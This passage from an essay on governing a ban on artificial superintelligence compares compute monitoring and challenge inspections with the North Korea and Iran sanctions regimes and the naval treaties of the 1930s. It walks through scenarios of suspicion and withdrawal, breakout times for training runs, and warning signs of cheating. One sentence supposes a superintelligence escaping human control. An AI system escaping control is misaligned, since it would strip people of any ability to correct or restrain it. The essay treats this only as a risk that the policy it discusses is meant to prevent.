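The sanctions on North Korea remained legally binding after the veto. In October 2024, eleven countries set up their own monitoring team, which had published two reports by May 2026. Some Security Council members seem to doubt that the team has the same authority as a UN body. In October 2026 the eleven countries and the European Union reaffirmed their support for monitoring, and North Korea called the policy a "strategic failure", according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions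 as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a "snapback" procedure to keep such vetoes from protecting Iran. If a participant complained that Iran had broken the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and Britain used the procedure to restore the sanctions in September 2025. But the Council never approved the experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions, and in September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Russia argued that the snapback was illegal and that the panel had no legal basis.

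Snapback restored the rules but could not provide anyone to monitor them. A coalition against ASI would need to appoint inspectors, and fund several years of their work, before any dispute arose. The MIRI draft would require its technical body to share everything it learned with both superpowers, so neither could hide a report from the other. But either could still prevent inspectors from learning anything by vetoing a challenge inspection.

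The draft's challenge inspections are based on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a better voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours. A council of two could adopt a similar rule by letting either member start an inspection. That would invite nuisance requests, though the draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. The convention's rule also has little practical record, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

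### After the United States left the Iran deal

A state that enforces an agreement can also abandon it. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, objecting that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles. European governments tried to keep trading with Iran, but the payment channel they created completed only one transaction before it closed in 2023.

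Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then broke them in stages. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and on enrichment. That November it resumed enrichment at its underground Fordow plant. In early 2021 it raised enrichment to 20% and then restricted inspections, and by April it was enriching to 60%. Its breakout time fell to a few weeks.

Iran called its early steps reversible and said the United States had broken the deal first. It had waited a year before taking those steps, which suggests that it would have kept to the limits for longer if it had received the promised trade. Critics of the deal argue that Iran would have expanded its programme anyway once the limits expired. As of November 2026, Iranian politicians were debating whether to leave the NPT itself, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

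By leaving, the United States also lost influence over enforcement. When it tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members objected, mostly because it was no longer a participant in the deal. UN sanctions on Iran did not return until the Europeans triggered the snapback five years later.

A ban on ASI would face this risk for much longer. If the ban had to last 20 years and each of five American presidential terms brought a 10% chance of withdrawal (an invented figure), the United States would have only a 59% chance of staying throughout. China's leaders could change their minds too. US Senate approval might make withdrawal politically harder but would not rule it out. In 2019 the United States left a Senate-approved treaty on intermediate-range missiles, saying Russia had violated it.

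### How suspicion could unravel the ban

The MIRI Technical Governance Team fears that an outside project could draw members into a race. The coalition could begin to collapse before any member decided to race. Suppose China suspects a project in Russia and quietly prepares a large data centre for training, in case the coalition fails to act. American intelligence notices new high-speed cables at the data centre and delayed inspections. The precaution looks like cheating to Washington, so the United States makes similar preparations. China takes these as confirmation of its own fears, and one government gives notice of withdrawal or starts training without it.

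Short breakout times make this more dangerous. A member with 100,000 H100s could take five days to answer an accusation, and the draft would give it another 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council approved a visit. Even if the council approved immediately, half of a 12-day run of 10^26 FLOP could be over by then. A government that expected such a delay would have a strong reason to prepare early.

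Naval arms control unravelled in a similar way. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons. In early 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan to confirm that it was not building larger ones. Japan refused, and the three governments used an escape clause in a newer treaty to raise their own limit to 45,000 tons. They were right to suspect Japan, which had already begun building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

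North Korea's withdrawal caused no such chain reaction. Du Preez and Potter predicted in 2003 that its neighbours were unlikely to follow soon because American nuclear protection made them safer, though they worried that a nuclear test might change Japan's mind. Despite North Korea's later tests, neither Japan nor South Korea has built nuclear weapons. Calls for a South Korean bomb have grown, but the country's alliance with the United States has so far restrained them.

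A ban on ASI would lack this protection, because a promise to retaliate would not help if a superintelligence had escaped human control. That makes the ban more likely to unravel than the NPT, especially if the suspected project is in a nuclear-armed state.

### What would slow the process

Members could agree beforehand on how to respond to a suspected project, for example by sharing evidence within a day, inviting inspectors into their own largest data centres and jointly cutting off the suspect's supplies. A member that wanted to take precautions would have to declare them, which would keep the others from mistaking them for cheating and make secret preparations much harder to excuse.

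Longer breakout times would also help. Members could store the fast cables that training needs under joint seals, since reinstalling them would take time and be visible to inspectors. The coalition would also need a penalty between a reprimand and expulsion, such as a temporary cut in a member's chip purchases, so it could punish a small violation without driving the member out.

Most early signs of a split have innocent explanations, so monitors would need to know what made each one more serious.

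| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would make it more worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed inspections | Military secrets at the site | Repeated delays after the coalition offered to protect the secrets |
| A member blocks the listing of a company for sanctions | Weak evidence | The member's own trade with that company is growing |
| Chip stockpiling | Spares for commercial services | The chips greatly exceed what declared data centres could use |
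| Demands that monitoring expire each year | Concern about permanent powers | The member is also buying weapons from a holdout |
| Vacant inspection posts | A dispute over nationality or pay | The member rejects every candidate |

The coalition should also have a response ready for any loss of monitoring. North Korea disabled the inspectors' cameras more than two weeks before it announced its withdrawal. A coalition that waited for formal notice would lose that time, which could be enough for a large training run.
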